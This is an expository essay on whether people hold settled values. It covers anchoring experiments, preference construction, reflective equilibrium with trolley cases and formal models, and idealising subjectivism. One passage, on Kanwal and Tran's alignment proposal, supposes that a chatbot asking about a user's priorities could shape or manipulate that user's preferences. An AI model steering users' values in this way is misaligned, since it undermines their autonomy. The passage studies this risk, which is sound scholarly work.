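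Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They had a clear view of which product was better but very little idea what either was worth to them.

People may not know what keyboards cost, so Ariely and colleagues also used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which has no market price. They played 132 people a 30-second sample and asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, answering three times for each length.

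People who started with 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who started with 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked for more for longer noises, in similar proportions. The gap did not close over the nine rounds, although people heard the noise again whenever their price was low enough.

The first number also had more influence than later ones. In another experiment, people priced three different noises after considering 10, 50 and 90 cents in turn, or the same amounts in reverse. For the last noise, those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, even though they had just considered 10, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45. An auction did not remove the effect. Bids within each group converged, but around a level influenced by that group's anchor.

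Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable values. A shopper might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine. She would refuse to pay $40, but her values don't determine whether she would pay $25, which is inside the range. If she happens to say yes, she treats that answer as a precedent. She will then value a rare wine at more than $25, and all her later prices will be consistent with each other.

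Consistent answers after the first one are poor evidence that a person had a value in mind before it. The people who started with 50 cents gave steady prices that rose sensibly with the length of the noise. Without the other group's answers to show otherwise, a researcher could easily have concluded that these people knew what peace and quiet was worth to them.

Researchers disagree about how strongly anchors affect what people will pay. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results from the wider literature and finds a large average effect. But *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* reports that anchoring is much more reliable for factual questions than for product prices, where replications have had mixed results, including one direct failure. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reported another failed replication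 and urged caution about striking first results. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the new data were entirely consistent with the old. A meta-analysis by Maniadis and others of 53 pricing studies found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported, and no clear difference when real money was involved. The threefold gap in keyboard prices is therefore probably not typical, but even a moderate effect means that part of a person's orderly set of prices can come from an irrelevant number.

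### How practice steadies a preference

Even if people construct their preferences, they presumably don't start from scratch for routine purchases like milk. Hoeffler and Ariely ran three studies on which kinds of experience make preferences more stable.

In one of them, 39 students made twelve choices, each from three microwave ovens that differed in price, capacity and power. They then rated all the ovens. In the first six rounds, 60 percent of choices conflicted with the final ratings, meaning that the student later rated a rejected oven higher than the chosen one. In the last six rounds, 49 percent did. The students also chose faster as they went along and became more confident about how much each feature mattered to them.

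The improvement was modest. Random choices of oven would conflict with a student's own ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began only slightly better than chance, and about half their later choices were still inconsistent. The later choices were also made closer in time to the ratings, which may account for some of the improvement.

Another of the studies suggests that effort matters as well as repetition. Students chose between unpleasant noises, with points as compensation. Some began with choices that involved a real trade-off, such as a louder noise for more points, while others began with easy choices, in which one option was the same noise for fewer points. All the students then made 45 difficult choices and rated the noises. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that early practice with trade-offs made preferences more stable, although the groups did not differ significantly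 in their total number of conflicts. A clearer result was that students who began with easy choices were more confident in their later preferences. A committee member who has only seen cases with an obvious answer might likewise feel certain of her priorities without having tested them.

Plott would expect practice to have much the same effect if people were discovering a preference they already had. Hoeffler and Ariely point out that experience can also change what a person wants. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. It would be odd to say that a drinker who disliked her first bitter beer had preferred it all along.

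### What people construct a preference from

An obvious objection to the construction view is that people need something to construct a preference from. The committee member can give weight to B's dependants only if she already cares about dependants. Even the simplest strategy, choosing by the most important feature, requires her to consider one feature more important than the others. It seems that construction presupposes values and so can't explain where they come from.

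How serious this objection is depends on what the view claims. In a strong version, there was nothing in the person for the answer to report before she was asked. In a moderate version, she already had basic values, such as caring about dependants and about people who have waited a long time, but no settled trade-off between them. The objection counts heavily against the strong version, at least as a claim about everything people value, but the moderate version already includes the objection's point.

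Most leading defenders of construction hold something like the moderate version. In a 1991 article subtitled "Is there anything there?", Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions. At one end, people have a ready value for any question a researcher might ask. At the other, they have stable values only on familiar questions and must work out other answers from a few basic values. Hoeffler and Ariely also deny that consumers come to a choice as a blank slate. David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, thought people had many goals that could not be measured on a common scale, and that there might be "nothing to be maximized".

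The experiments mostly fit the moderate version too. People in the betting studies wanted to win more and lose less, and presumably would have wanted this however the experimenters put the question. The noise experiments separate the two versions more directly. Ariely and colleagues found that the anchor changed how much money people demanded, but not how they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. So the participants did seem to have a fairly definite dislike of the noise, but no definite idea of how much money would make up for it.

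The effect also appeared in an experiment without money, so it wasn't caused by the difficulty of comparing a noise with something as abstract as money. People chose between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Half had first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to a medium-sized drink, and the other half three minutes. On average, the first group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink, and the second group 162 seconds. Both groups would accept more noise to avoid a larger drink. They knew that both things were unpleasant and that more was worse, but an arbitrary number had a large effect on how they traded one for the other.

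The strong version has better support when the experience itself is ambiguous. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, some students considered whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if they were paid. Those who had thought about paying were later more willing to attend for free. The question seems to have affected whether the reading was a treat or a chore to them, not just how much it was worth. Still, the students must already have cared about enjoying themselves and not wasting an evening. The strong version may be right about a particular poetry reading, but it is hard to see how it could be right about all of a person's values at once.

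Under the moderate version, the committee member needs to construct her values only when the question is hard. She doesn't need to if one patient has waited longer, has more dependants and would gain more years of life, provided these are the only things she cares about. The experiments described here give little reason to believe that she has an exact, hidden trade-off that every procedure distorts, though they can't rule it out. Such a trade-off wouldn't help explain her answers if the form of the question and the starting number account for them.

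### Building a preference with someone else's help

If a question helps to produce the answer, the person asking it is partly responsible for that answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic drew this conclusion about surveys that ask what people would pay to protect wetlands or clean up the air. They wanted survey designers to think of themselves as architects who help build values, rather than archaeologists who uncover them, and to take people through the competing considerations step by step. The philosopher Douglas MacLean similarly argued that a doctor who sets out the options for a patient is partly constructing the patient's preference, and should do so deliberately but without taking over the decision.

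Neither proposal guarantees a unique answer. Slovic accepts that quite different justifications for a treatment could be equally legitimate if the patient reached them thoughtfully. Two equally careful doctors might therefore help the same patient reach opposite decisions, and on this view neither decision would necessarily be a mistake.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply the construction view to people who use AI systems. Much research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act in line with human values, treats people's preferences as fixed targets for a system to infer. Kanwal and Tran argue that an AI system that regularly talks to someone also helps form their preferences, and that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. Unlike a printed survey, a chatbot can choose each question based on the previous answer. If the committee member discussed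 the kidney decision with a chatbot, her priorities could develop differently depending on whether it first asked about waiting time or dependants.

Their paper is a theoretical proposal and reports no experiment on this. They describe preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to abstract values, which change relatively slowly. This is close to the moderate version. If people had no values before the conversation, it would be hard to say what a manipulative chatbot had distorted. The layered account partly solves this problem, because a critic can at least ask whether the new preference serves the basic values a person already had.

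But basic values can't settle the matter when the chatbot has influenced only the trade-off between them. Kanwal and Tran propose further standards, including that a person's preferences develop coherently and that she endorse them on reflection. Coherence by itself is a weak safeguard, since the people who priced unpleasant noises were coherent too. Much more depends on what reflection can add, and on whether the person would have endorsed a different trade-off just as readily if the conversation had started differently.

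## Reflective equilibrium and how it differs from constructing a preference

Someone who discovers that her answers depend on how a question was asked may use reflective equilibrium to work out what she thinks. She moves back and forth between her judgements about particular cases and general principles that might explain them, revising one or the other when they conflict, until they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and far more philosophers use it than openly endorse it.

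The experiments on prices and unpleasant noises showed that preference construction can also leave a person with consistent answers, so reflective equilibrium has to involve more than consistency.

### Which judgements count

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 while writing about logic. People defend an inference by showing that it follows an accepted rule, and defend the rule by showing that it fits the inferences they accept. Goodman thought this circle was harmless. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. John Rawls later named the method and brought it into ethics to justify his theory of justice (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*).

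In a 1951 paper, Rawls accepted only judgements that people make after careful inquiry, with nothing to gain from the outcome and with a feeling of certainty. He also wanted evidence that competent people at other times and places had judged similar cases the same way. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a seminar handout, notes a further condition, which Rawls later dropped: the person must not have reached the judgement by consciously applying a principle. A judgement reached that way would not be an independent test of the principle.

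In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked for "considered judgements". A person makes these when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, has no personal stake and feels confident.

These conditions exclude the committee member's choice between patients A and B, because she hesitated over it and then switched. She can start instead from her judgements about easier cases, such as that nobody should get a kidney because of their race or because they bribed the surgeon. Rawls hoped that principles fitted to judgements like these would help with questions on which people are unsure. In reflective equilibrium, she would therefore approach the hard question through easier ones, rather than answer it directly as she would in a survey.

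Some philosophers think Rawls was too strict about which judgements to start from. David Lewis was willing to start from any opinion. Joseph Raz objected that it makes little sense to leave out hesitant judgements if the aim is to describe someone's moral outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who also feels a weak, ill-defined pull towards equality. If he has to discard that feeling before he begins, he will never find out whether a principle could support it.

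### One round of revision

Suppose the committee member considers two well-known cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless she diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, she can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. She is confident that she may divert the trolley and that she must not push the man.

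She starts with the principle that one should always save the greatest number of lives. This explains her judgement about the switch, but it implies that she should push the man. She then tries the principle that one should never kill one person to save others, which fits her judgement about the footbridge but forbids diverting the trolley.

So she looks more closely at how the cases differ. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley. In the switch case, her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. This suggests a new principle that fits both of her judgements: save the greatest number, but never by using someone's death as a means.

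So far the principle only summarises what she already thought. She then applies it to a variation by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. The side track now loops back to the main one, and the trolley would come round and kill the five if the worker's body did not stop it. Diverting the trolley would use his death as a means, so her principle forbids it. But diverting it still seems acceptable to her, and she wonders whether a few more metres of track can make that much difference.

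She has to give something up. She could keep the principle and decide that she was wrong about the loop. She could keep her judgement about the loop and go back to saving the greatest number, but then she would have to push the man. Or she could look for a more complicated principle, at the risk of ending up with a separate exception for every case. Suppose she finds that she is surer of the ban on using people than of her reaction to the loop. She gives up the reaction, and her principle and judgements agree until a new case brings them into conflict.

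Her principle does not apply to the two kidney patients, since giving the organ to one does not use the other's death as a means. To decide between them, she would need another round of reflection, with principles about benefit, waiting and family responsibilities.

### The narrow and wide versions

In that example the committee member tested principles only against her own judgements about cases, which is called narrow reflective equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares it to writing a grammar, since the principles describe a person's moral sensibility in the way a grammar describes a speaker's command of a language.

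To reach wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls favoured and Norman Daniels set out in detail in 1979, she should also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about what a person is and how moral reactions arise. Ideally she would consider every principle she might plausibly accept, though Rawls doubted that anyone could do this.

The additional material could move her in either direction. Peter Singer argued that the horror of pushing someone is an evolved response to killing at close quarters, and he saw no moral importance in whether a way of killing was available a million years ago or only for the past two centuries. If this persuades her, she will trust her footbridge judgement less, and saving the greatest number will look more attractive. A theory of what it means to respect a person might make her trust it more, by explaining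 why using someone's death is worse than causing it as a side effect.

Daniels added the condition that a background theory should have some support beyond the judgements the principle already fits. If she accepts the theory of respect only because it forbids pushing the man, she has counted the same judgement twice. The theory would help more if it also explained her views on lying or on operating on patients without their consent.

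### Giving a position a score

Philosophers have often complained that all this is too vague. What counts as a good fit, and how much should a person be willing to give up for it? Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, answered with a computer model of the narrow version. (Background theories can enter it only as fixed assumptions about what follows from what.)

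In the model, a person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles and everything they imply. Her position gets a score between 0 and 1, which is a weighted average of three measures:

- Account is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. It falls most when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and falls slightly when the theory implies something she hasn't accepted.
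- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness falls when she drops or reverses a commitment she started with. She loses nothing by adding new ones.

The program finds the theory that scores best given her initial commitments. It then finds the commitments that score best given that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Since every change raises the score and the number of possible positions is finite, the process always ends.

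The trolley example can be scored by hand because it has only six sentences: the committee member's judgements on the three cases and the three principles she considered. Suppose she starts with the judgements that came naturally to her, which were to divert the trolley, not to push the man, and to divert the trolley onto the loop. No principle fits all three judgements. The table uses the weights from Beisbart and colleagues' main examples, 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. In each row, she has adjusted her judgements to fit her theory.

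| Theory she ends with | Judgements reversed | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the greatest number | Footbridge | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Save the greatest number, but never by using a death | Loop | 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Never kill one to save others | Switch and loop | 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.989 |
| The three judgements, with no general principle | None | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.939 |

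Faithfulness is 1 minus the square of the share of sentences on which she has abandoned a commitment. With one reversal out of six, that is 1 − (1/6)², or 0.97.

The two best positions tie, although one requires her to push the man and the other forbids it. When positions tie, the program picks one at random. Here it would have to pick at random in the first step, when choosing a theory, and she would then reverse whichever judgement conflicted with that theory. Beisbart and colleagues report a similar tie in one of their four examples.

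The tie would disappear if she were surer of one judgement than the other, as she was when she gave up her view of the loop. The published model leaves out strength of commitment, though its designers say it would be easy to add. So whether reflection has one best outcome for her may depend on whether she already held one judgement more firmly than the other.

The result also depends on the weights. If we swap the weights for account and faithfulness, reversing a judgement counts against a position more than a contradiction does. In the best positions, she then keeps all three judgements and a principle that conflicts with one of them. Beisbart and colleagues count a position as an equilibrium only if the theory and the commitments are consistent, so with these weights she has no equilibrium.

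They leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, vary with the topic or are up to the person. If the weights are up to her, she faces another trade-off like the one that gave her trouble with the kidney. She may care about simple principles and about respecting her original judgements, without having settled how much of one she would give up for the other.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same end

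Beisbart and colleagues ran their program from 500 random sets of commitments, and 95 percent of the runs ended at a position with the highest possible score. But more than one position can have the highest score, and which positions score highest can depend on the starting commitments.

Later simulations applied the same model to thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments. Some runs ended in a full equilibrium, where the position has the best possible score and the theory implies everything the person accepts and nothing else. About three-quarters of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium led to only one. When two different starting points each led to only one, they led to the same one only about a quarter of the time. Reflection did bring people closer together, raising the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7 percent to 31 percent.

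These figures could be too pessimistic about real people, since the views of two hospital committee members overlap far more than two random sets of sentences do. They could also be too optimistic, since the simulations used only seven sentences and their negations, and a real moral question involves many more, which leaves more room for ties. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared the model with three variants and found that the best choice depended on the context.

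Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled people who meet cases one at a time, as the committee member did. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A rule has a central case and a tolerance. For example, a rule centred on YYYN with a tolerance of a quarter covers every case that differs from YYYN in at most one of the four features.

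Suppose someone with this rule has a strong intuition that it should also cover NYYY, which differs from the central case in two features. She can ignore the intuition, put the case off until later, change the central case or change the tolerance. Changing one feature of the central case, to make it either NYYN or YYYY, would make the rule cover NYYY, but the two resulting rules would differ on cases she hasn't met yet.

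Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who did not talk to one another. When the people in a group began with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They diverged less when they started from the same rule, but they diverged more as they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to choose differently. They came close to agreement only when they also ranked the features and handled conflicts in the same way, had the same number of intuitions, and met the cases in the same order.

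The order of cases is the most troubling item on that list for the view that reflection reveals a value the person already had. Her starting rule and her way of handling conflicts are arguably part of her outlook, but she may have heard about the footbridge case before the loop case purely by chance. The simulation probably exaggerates this problem, because the simulated people never reopen a case they have judged, while a careful person can.

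### Describing a moral outlook or deciding what to believe

In 2003, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished two views of what reflective equilibrium is for. On the descriptive reading, it is a way to describe a moral conception that a person or group already has, while on the deliberative reading it is a way to decide what to believe. Scanlon thought the deliberative reading was more important.

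When the committee member gave up her judgement about the loop, she may have been describing her own conception or deliberating. If she was describing it, her conception had forbidden diverting the trolley all along, and her earlier judgement was a slip, much as a native speaker may accept a long ungrammatical sentence because he lost track of the verb. If she was deliberating, she changed her mind, and nothing about her need have forbidden diverting the trolley beforehand.

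Only the descriptive reading of reflective equilibrium requires a person to have settled values before she reflects, because she needs something to describe. Even then, those values need not cover every case. Native speakers have no clear view on whether some odd sentences are grammatical, and an accurate grammar could leave those sentences open. Similarly, when two positions tie, the most accurate description of her outlook may be that it doesn't decide between them.

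Rawls's writing supports both readings. He compared the search for principles of justice to describing a speaker's sense of grammar, and he once called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology". But he also wrote that people may want to change their considered judgements once they see the principles behind them, even when those principles fit perfectly. That would be strange if the aim were only to describe those judgements. As Rawls pointed out, an astronomer who dislikes an accurate account of the planets' motions can't change the motions. In an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniels also described an equilibrium as the end of a deliberative process in which people revise their beliefs.

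The deliberative reading seems to match how most philosophers use the method. It also weakens the link between reflection and prior values, because a person can deliberate her way to a firm, well-defended view whether or not she started with one. If she says after a month of thought that she has worked out her position on sacrifice, that is good evidence that she has one now but poor evidence that she had it a month ago.

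### How this differs from constructing a preference

On the deliberative reading, reflective equilibrium is itself a way of constructing a view. But it is quite unlike what psychologists think happens when someone puts a price on a bet or a keyboard.

| | Constructing a preference on the spot | Reaching reflective equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Whatever the question brings to mind, including irrelevant numbers | Considered judgements and principles, plus arguments and background theories in the wide version |
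| What drives revision | The form of the question and the need for an answer | Conflicts between judgements and principles |
| Whether the person would endorse the process | Often not, once she saw how it worked | Usually, because she could give a reason for each change |
| Whether the result should last | Perhaps only until someone puts the question differently | Until a new case or argument gives her a reason to revise it |
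| What authority it has | It shows what she wants when asked in that way | It is a view she can defend to other people, though it may be wrong |

The contrast is clearest when people learn what influenced their answers. A student who discovers that his social security number influenced his price for the keyboard has a reason to withdraw that price. The committee member already knows that she gave up her judgement about the loop because of a principle, which was the point of the exercise. But she might be less comfortable if she learned that she would have kept the judgement and dropped the principle had she seen the cases in a different order. Her equilibrium would then depend partly on something irrelevant, as the student's price did.

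An answer reached through reflective equilibrium may not be permanent. Rawls described even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination, as provisional. The philosopher David Copp objected that this makes the standard of justification unstable, since a person may change her mind even when the relevant facts haven't changed. Defenders can reply that a change should at least have a reason. If the committee member reversed her view of the loop every few days without hearing a new argument, she would have good reason to doubt that she had reached an equilibrium. On the construction view, she should expect such changes, so they give her no similar reason to worry.

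The difference in authority matters only for some choices. Nobody needs a principle to justify choosing a microwave oven, so a preference formed in the shop is enough. But a hospital committee owes the patient who doesn't get the kidney a better explanation than whatever came to mind when a member read the form, even if that is truly how the member decided.

In both processes, the answer changes the materials it came from. A shopper's first price for a wine becomes a precedent for her later ones. The committee member who adopts the ban on using people stops trusting the reaction that counted against it, so her judgements then fit her principle partly because she changed them to fit. The philosopher Catherine Elgin worried that beliefs might support one another merely because someone had disregarded whatever didn't suit them. She therefore gave initial commitments a presumption in their favour,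 though a person may still override them.

Some cases fall between the two. The step-by-step surveys that Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed are a form of construction fairly close to reflective equilibrium. By contrast, some people who gave conflicting answers about bets changed an answer only after hearing how an experimenter could take their money. They had made their answers consistent, but had not necessarily found a better reason for either one.

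### When the starting judgements are unreliable

Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had explained why a person's confidence in a moral belief should make the belief credible. If it doesn't, fitting her beliefs together may produce only a coherent fiction.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened this objection in 2010 by imagining someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random. He could be calm, well informed and confident, and have nothing to gain, so his judgement would meet Rawls's conditions for a starting point. He might also follow the method carefully and still hold the judgement at the end. Kelly and McGrath suggested that the method should start only from judgements that are already justified. But then much of the justification would come from outside the method.

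Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, think this objection overemphasizes the starting point. They argue that people should bring doubtful judgements into the process and assess them there, and that critics overlook how much a person's other views, and other people, can do to correct those judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that filtering judgements in advance requires standards, which might conflict with the theories the person would accept after reflection.

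This reply works well for ordinary prejudice. Someone who thinks patients of one race deserve less care usually also has beliefs about suffering and fairness that conflict with that view. The reply works less well for Kelly and McGrath's imaginary killer, who may have no other beliefs that conflict with his.

Baumberger and Brun concede more to the critics. They hold that justification requires not only coherence but also that enough of a person's commitments have some credibility of their own. They can therefore say that the killer's view is unjustified however coherent it is, but they still have to answer Brandt by explaining where that credibility comes from. Scanlon accepted that someone might search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in holding the principles he ends up with. That seems right, since careful work in science does not guarantee a justified view either.

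Brandt, Kelly and McGrath asked whether moral beliefs are justified, not whether a person's values are settled. But a version of the objection applies to settled values too, because a person's judgements can be an unreliable guide to what she cares about.

The committee member might favour the patient who has waited longest only because the form lists waiting time first. If she is calm, confident and well informed, and has no stake in the decision, her judgement still meets Rawls's conditions. A principle fitted to it would then base a rule about who gets a kidney on the layout of a form. She would probably notice only if the rule clashed with something else she cared about, or if someone told her how the form might have affected her. Wide reflective equilibrium would let her take that information into account. But she would then have to work out what she would have thought if the form had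 been different, and there may be several equally good answers, one for each layout.

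## The view that a person's values are what ideal reflection would conclude

Suppose the committee member could reflect without limits. She could meet both patients' families, see how each patient's next ten years would go, and hear every argument about whether a long wait entitles someone to a kidney. If she would then choose patient B, many philosophers would say that her values already favour B, even if she never reflects in this way.

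The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this position idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person because she would value it after some process that improved her knowledge or her thinking. On this view, if she would then choose to give the kidney to B, that choice makes B the right answer for her. A moral realist may also think that a perfectly informed person would choose B, but only because B ought to get the kidney and such a person would recognise this.

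### From what people want to what they would want

The simplest theory of this kind is that whatever a person wants is good for her. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects. People can also fail to want things that would suit them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines having no desire to eat pineapple but loving it once he tried it. Both examples suggest looking at what a person would want if she knew more.

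But a well-informed person may want things that are no use to her actual self. Shemmer describes a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self would like a hard mathematical problem to work on, and the labourer would get nothing out of one. In 1986 Peter Railton dealt with this by treating the informed self as an adviser. His account of a person's good comes to this:

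x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want x, or to pursue it.

A+ is A with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances. She makes no errors in reasoning or in choosing means to her ends, and she is thinking about A's actual situation. Railton was defining what is good for a person, but the committee member is deciding about other people, so we can adapt his formula to say that her values favour patient B if and only if her fully informed self would want her to choose B.

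Roderick Firth (1952) used the same idea to give an account of moral rightness, Richard Brandt (1979) of rational desire, and Michael Smith (1994) of reasons for action. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defined values as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

| Philosopher | Whose reactions count | What they determine |
|---|---|---|
| Firth | An imaginary observer who knows every non-moral fact and is impartial and dispassionate | Whether an act is right |
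| Brandt | The person, after repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts | Which of her desires are rational |
| Railton | The person, fully informed and advising her actual self | What is good for her |
| Lewis | "We", after imagining the thing as fully as possible | What is valuable |
| Smith | Any fully rational person | What there is reason to do |

Firth's observer need not share any of the committee member's concerns, so the observer's reaction is a poor guide to what she values. Brandt's and Railton's theories are more relevant to what she values because they start from her own concerns.

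### A fact about reflection that nobody has done

On this view, a person's values can be settled before she reflects, much as the product of two ten-digit numbers is fixed before anyone multiplies them. Her present concerns and habits of thought already determine what she would conclude after ideal reflection. If she chose option A before reflecting but would conclude that option B is better, her choice was a mistake.

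The view is compatible with the experiments on bets and unpleasant noises. An idealising subjectivist can accept that people often have no ready-made ranking to report, because on this view a person's value is settled as long as there is a fact about what she would conclude after ideal reflection. Even a person who constructs a different answer every week might reach the same conclusion each time if she could reflect for long enough.

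But this view works only if reflection would lead to one particular conclusion. Suppose nobody tossed a coin at noon. A toss would have given heads or tails, but there may be no fact about which. Likewise, the committee member might be certain to reach some conclusion about the kidney without there being any particular conclusion she would reach.

### The order in which she learns things

Carlsmith thinks the order in which a person learns things may affect their values, even if they eventually have full information, meaning everything relevant. For example, a man might meet a partner who loves the Stoics, move to another state to be with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. Had he met someone else, he might have ended up with quite different values, and reading Seneca later might not have led him to the values he has now.

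In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor suggests how this could happen even in careful reflection. People may become more attached to their principles each time they make those principles fit their other beliefs. Suppose the committee member will hear ten equally good arguments, five for each patient. Each counts for one point, except that an argument against the patient she currently favours counts for half. The patient whose five arguments she hears first will win by 5 points to 2.5.

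Discounting arguments this crudely seems to be a bias that ideal reflection would remove. But people also have sensible reasons to interpret new arguments in light of what they already accept, and it is hard to say how much of this is too much when there is no independent right answer to check against. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, people's conclusions came close to agreeing only when they considered cases in the same order, among other conditions.

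Carlsmith's example of a persuasive novel raises a related problem. The novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but it regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterwards she would say it opened her eyes. Full information presumably includes the novel, so whether she is "really" an egoist depends on whether its effect on her counts as learning. Loeb (1995) thought a problem of this general kind was fatal to full-information theories. Those theories depend on what information would cause a person to want, and Loeb thought this couldn't capture the sense in which informed desires are supposed to be better.

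### Choosing the ideal conditions

Gloor describes what ideal reflection might look like. A person lives in a comfortable house by a lake, with an AI adviser that knows all of philosophy. She can talk to simulated historical figures and run experiments on copies of herself to find out, for example, what she would have valued if she had read the same philosophers in a different order.

A person attempting ideal reflection would have to make many decisions before she could start. If she reflects alone, loneliness may affect her conclusions, and if she brings friends, she may take on their values. She has to decide whether to enhance her mind and whether she would still trust the result. In Gloor's setting, the outside world is paused, so nobody urgently needs her help. That gives her time to think, but it may also make her care less about urgent problems.

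David Enoch asked in 2005 why subjectivists should want to improve a person's desires. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to change the battery in her watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, even a failing watch would be right. Enoch argued that if desires likewise make things good for a person, rather than helping her detect what is good, it is unclear why her actual desires should need correcting.

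Sobel replies that a person needs an accurate idea of what she is choosing. Someone running an ice cream test may have the taster cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order, without supposing that there is a flavour she ought to like. This is a good reason to include information about the options in ideal reflection, but a weaker reason to include calmness, empathy or a liking for simple principles, which philosophers often add. The ice cream test could also fail to find a favourite, because the taster might always prefer whichever flavour comes first. Varying the order would reveal that pattern but would not show which flavour she likes best.

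Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the conditions, and finds difficulties with each.

One way to define ideal reflection is to look for conditions that are ideal whatever the person's attitudes, and the best candidate is full information. But if the committee member can't work out from the facts she has now how much waiting matters compared with dependants, it is not obvious why having all the facts would help. A being that knew everything might also be a stranger to her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around and can explain their appeal only as "kind of like happiness". Carlsmith would be tempted to choose a world of happy puppies instead, and it is unclear which of them would be mistaken.

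Another option is to define ideal reflection by whatever conditions the person herself favours. But she may be as torn about these conditions as she is about the kidney. She might trust both the judgement she makes alone in her office and the one she makes just after meeting B's children. Even if she had a clear preference, this approach would put it beyond criticism, even though people do make mistakes about how to think.

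The last way to choose the conditions for ideal reflection is to use the ones the person would favour after ideal reflection. This is circular, like telling a group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. We could require only that she would approve of the process after going through it, but effective brainwashing would pass that test. Adding more checks doesn't help much either, because even if ten copies of her thought about each step for a thousand years, she could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies.

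Shemmer finds a further circularity in Railton's version. An informed self could want things for the actual person that serve only the informed self, much as a man might want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would rule these out, but being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for them, which is what the theory was meant to define.

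### Comparing lives from the inside

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) and *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) question whether a fully informed adviser is possible. The adviser would have to know what each of a person's possible lives would be like for the person living it, and then compare them all from a single point of view.

Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a resolutely obtuse one. Each life would develop some sensibilities and stifle others, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. An adviser who could appreciate both lives from the inside would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

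The adviser might instead live the lives one after another. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two versions. If she remembers her earlier lives, the memories will keep her from experiencing the later ones as an ordinary person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the same life differently at different times, and it is unclear how to combine her judgments.

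Krister Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* has a more everyday example. Suppose that if a woman marries, she will develop high standards for marriage and think that hers falls short. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she had married. She will prefer the other life whichever one she has, so asking her after she has experienced either one won't settle which is better for her.

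Norlin thinks Rosati showed only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Norlin also points out that the argument applies only to theories that require knowing everything about a person's options. A theory based on what she would want if she knew all that she was capable of knowing would not be affected. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that requiring less information might avoid the objection. Gwern adds that Sobel seems to require an adviser who never makes mistakes, a standard that perhaps no moral theory could meet.

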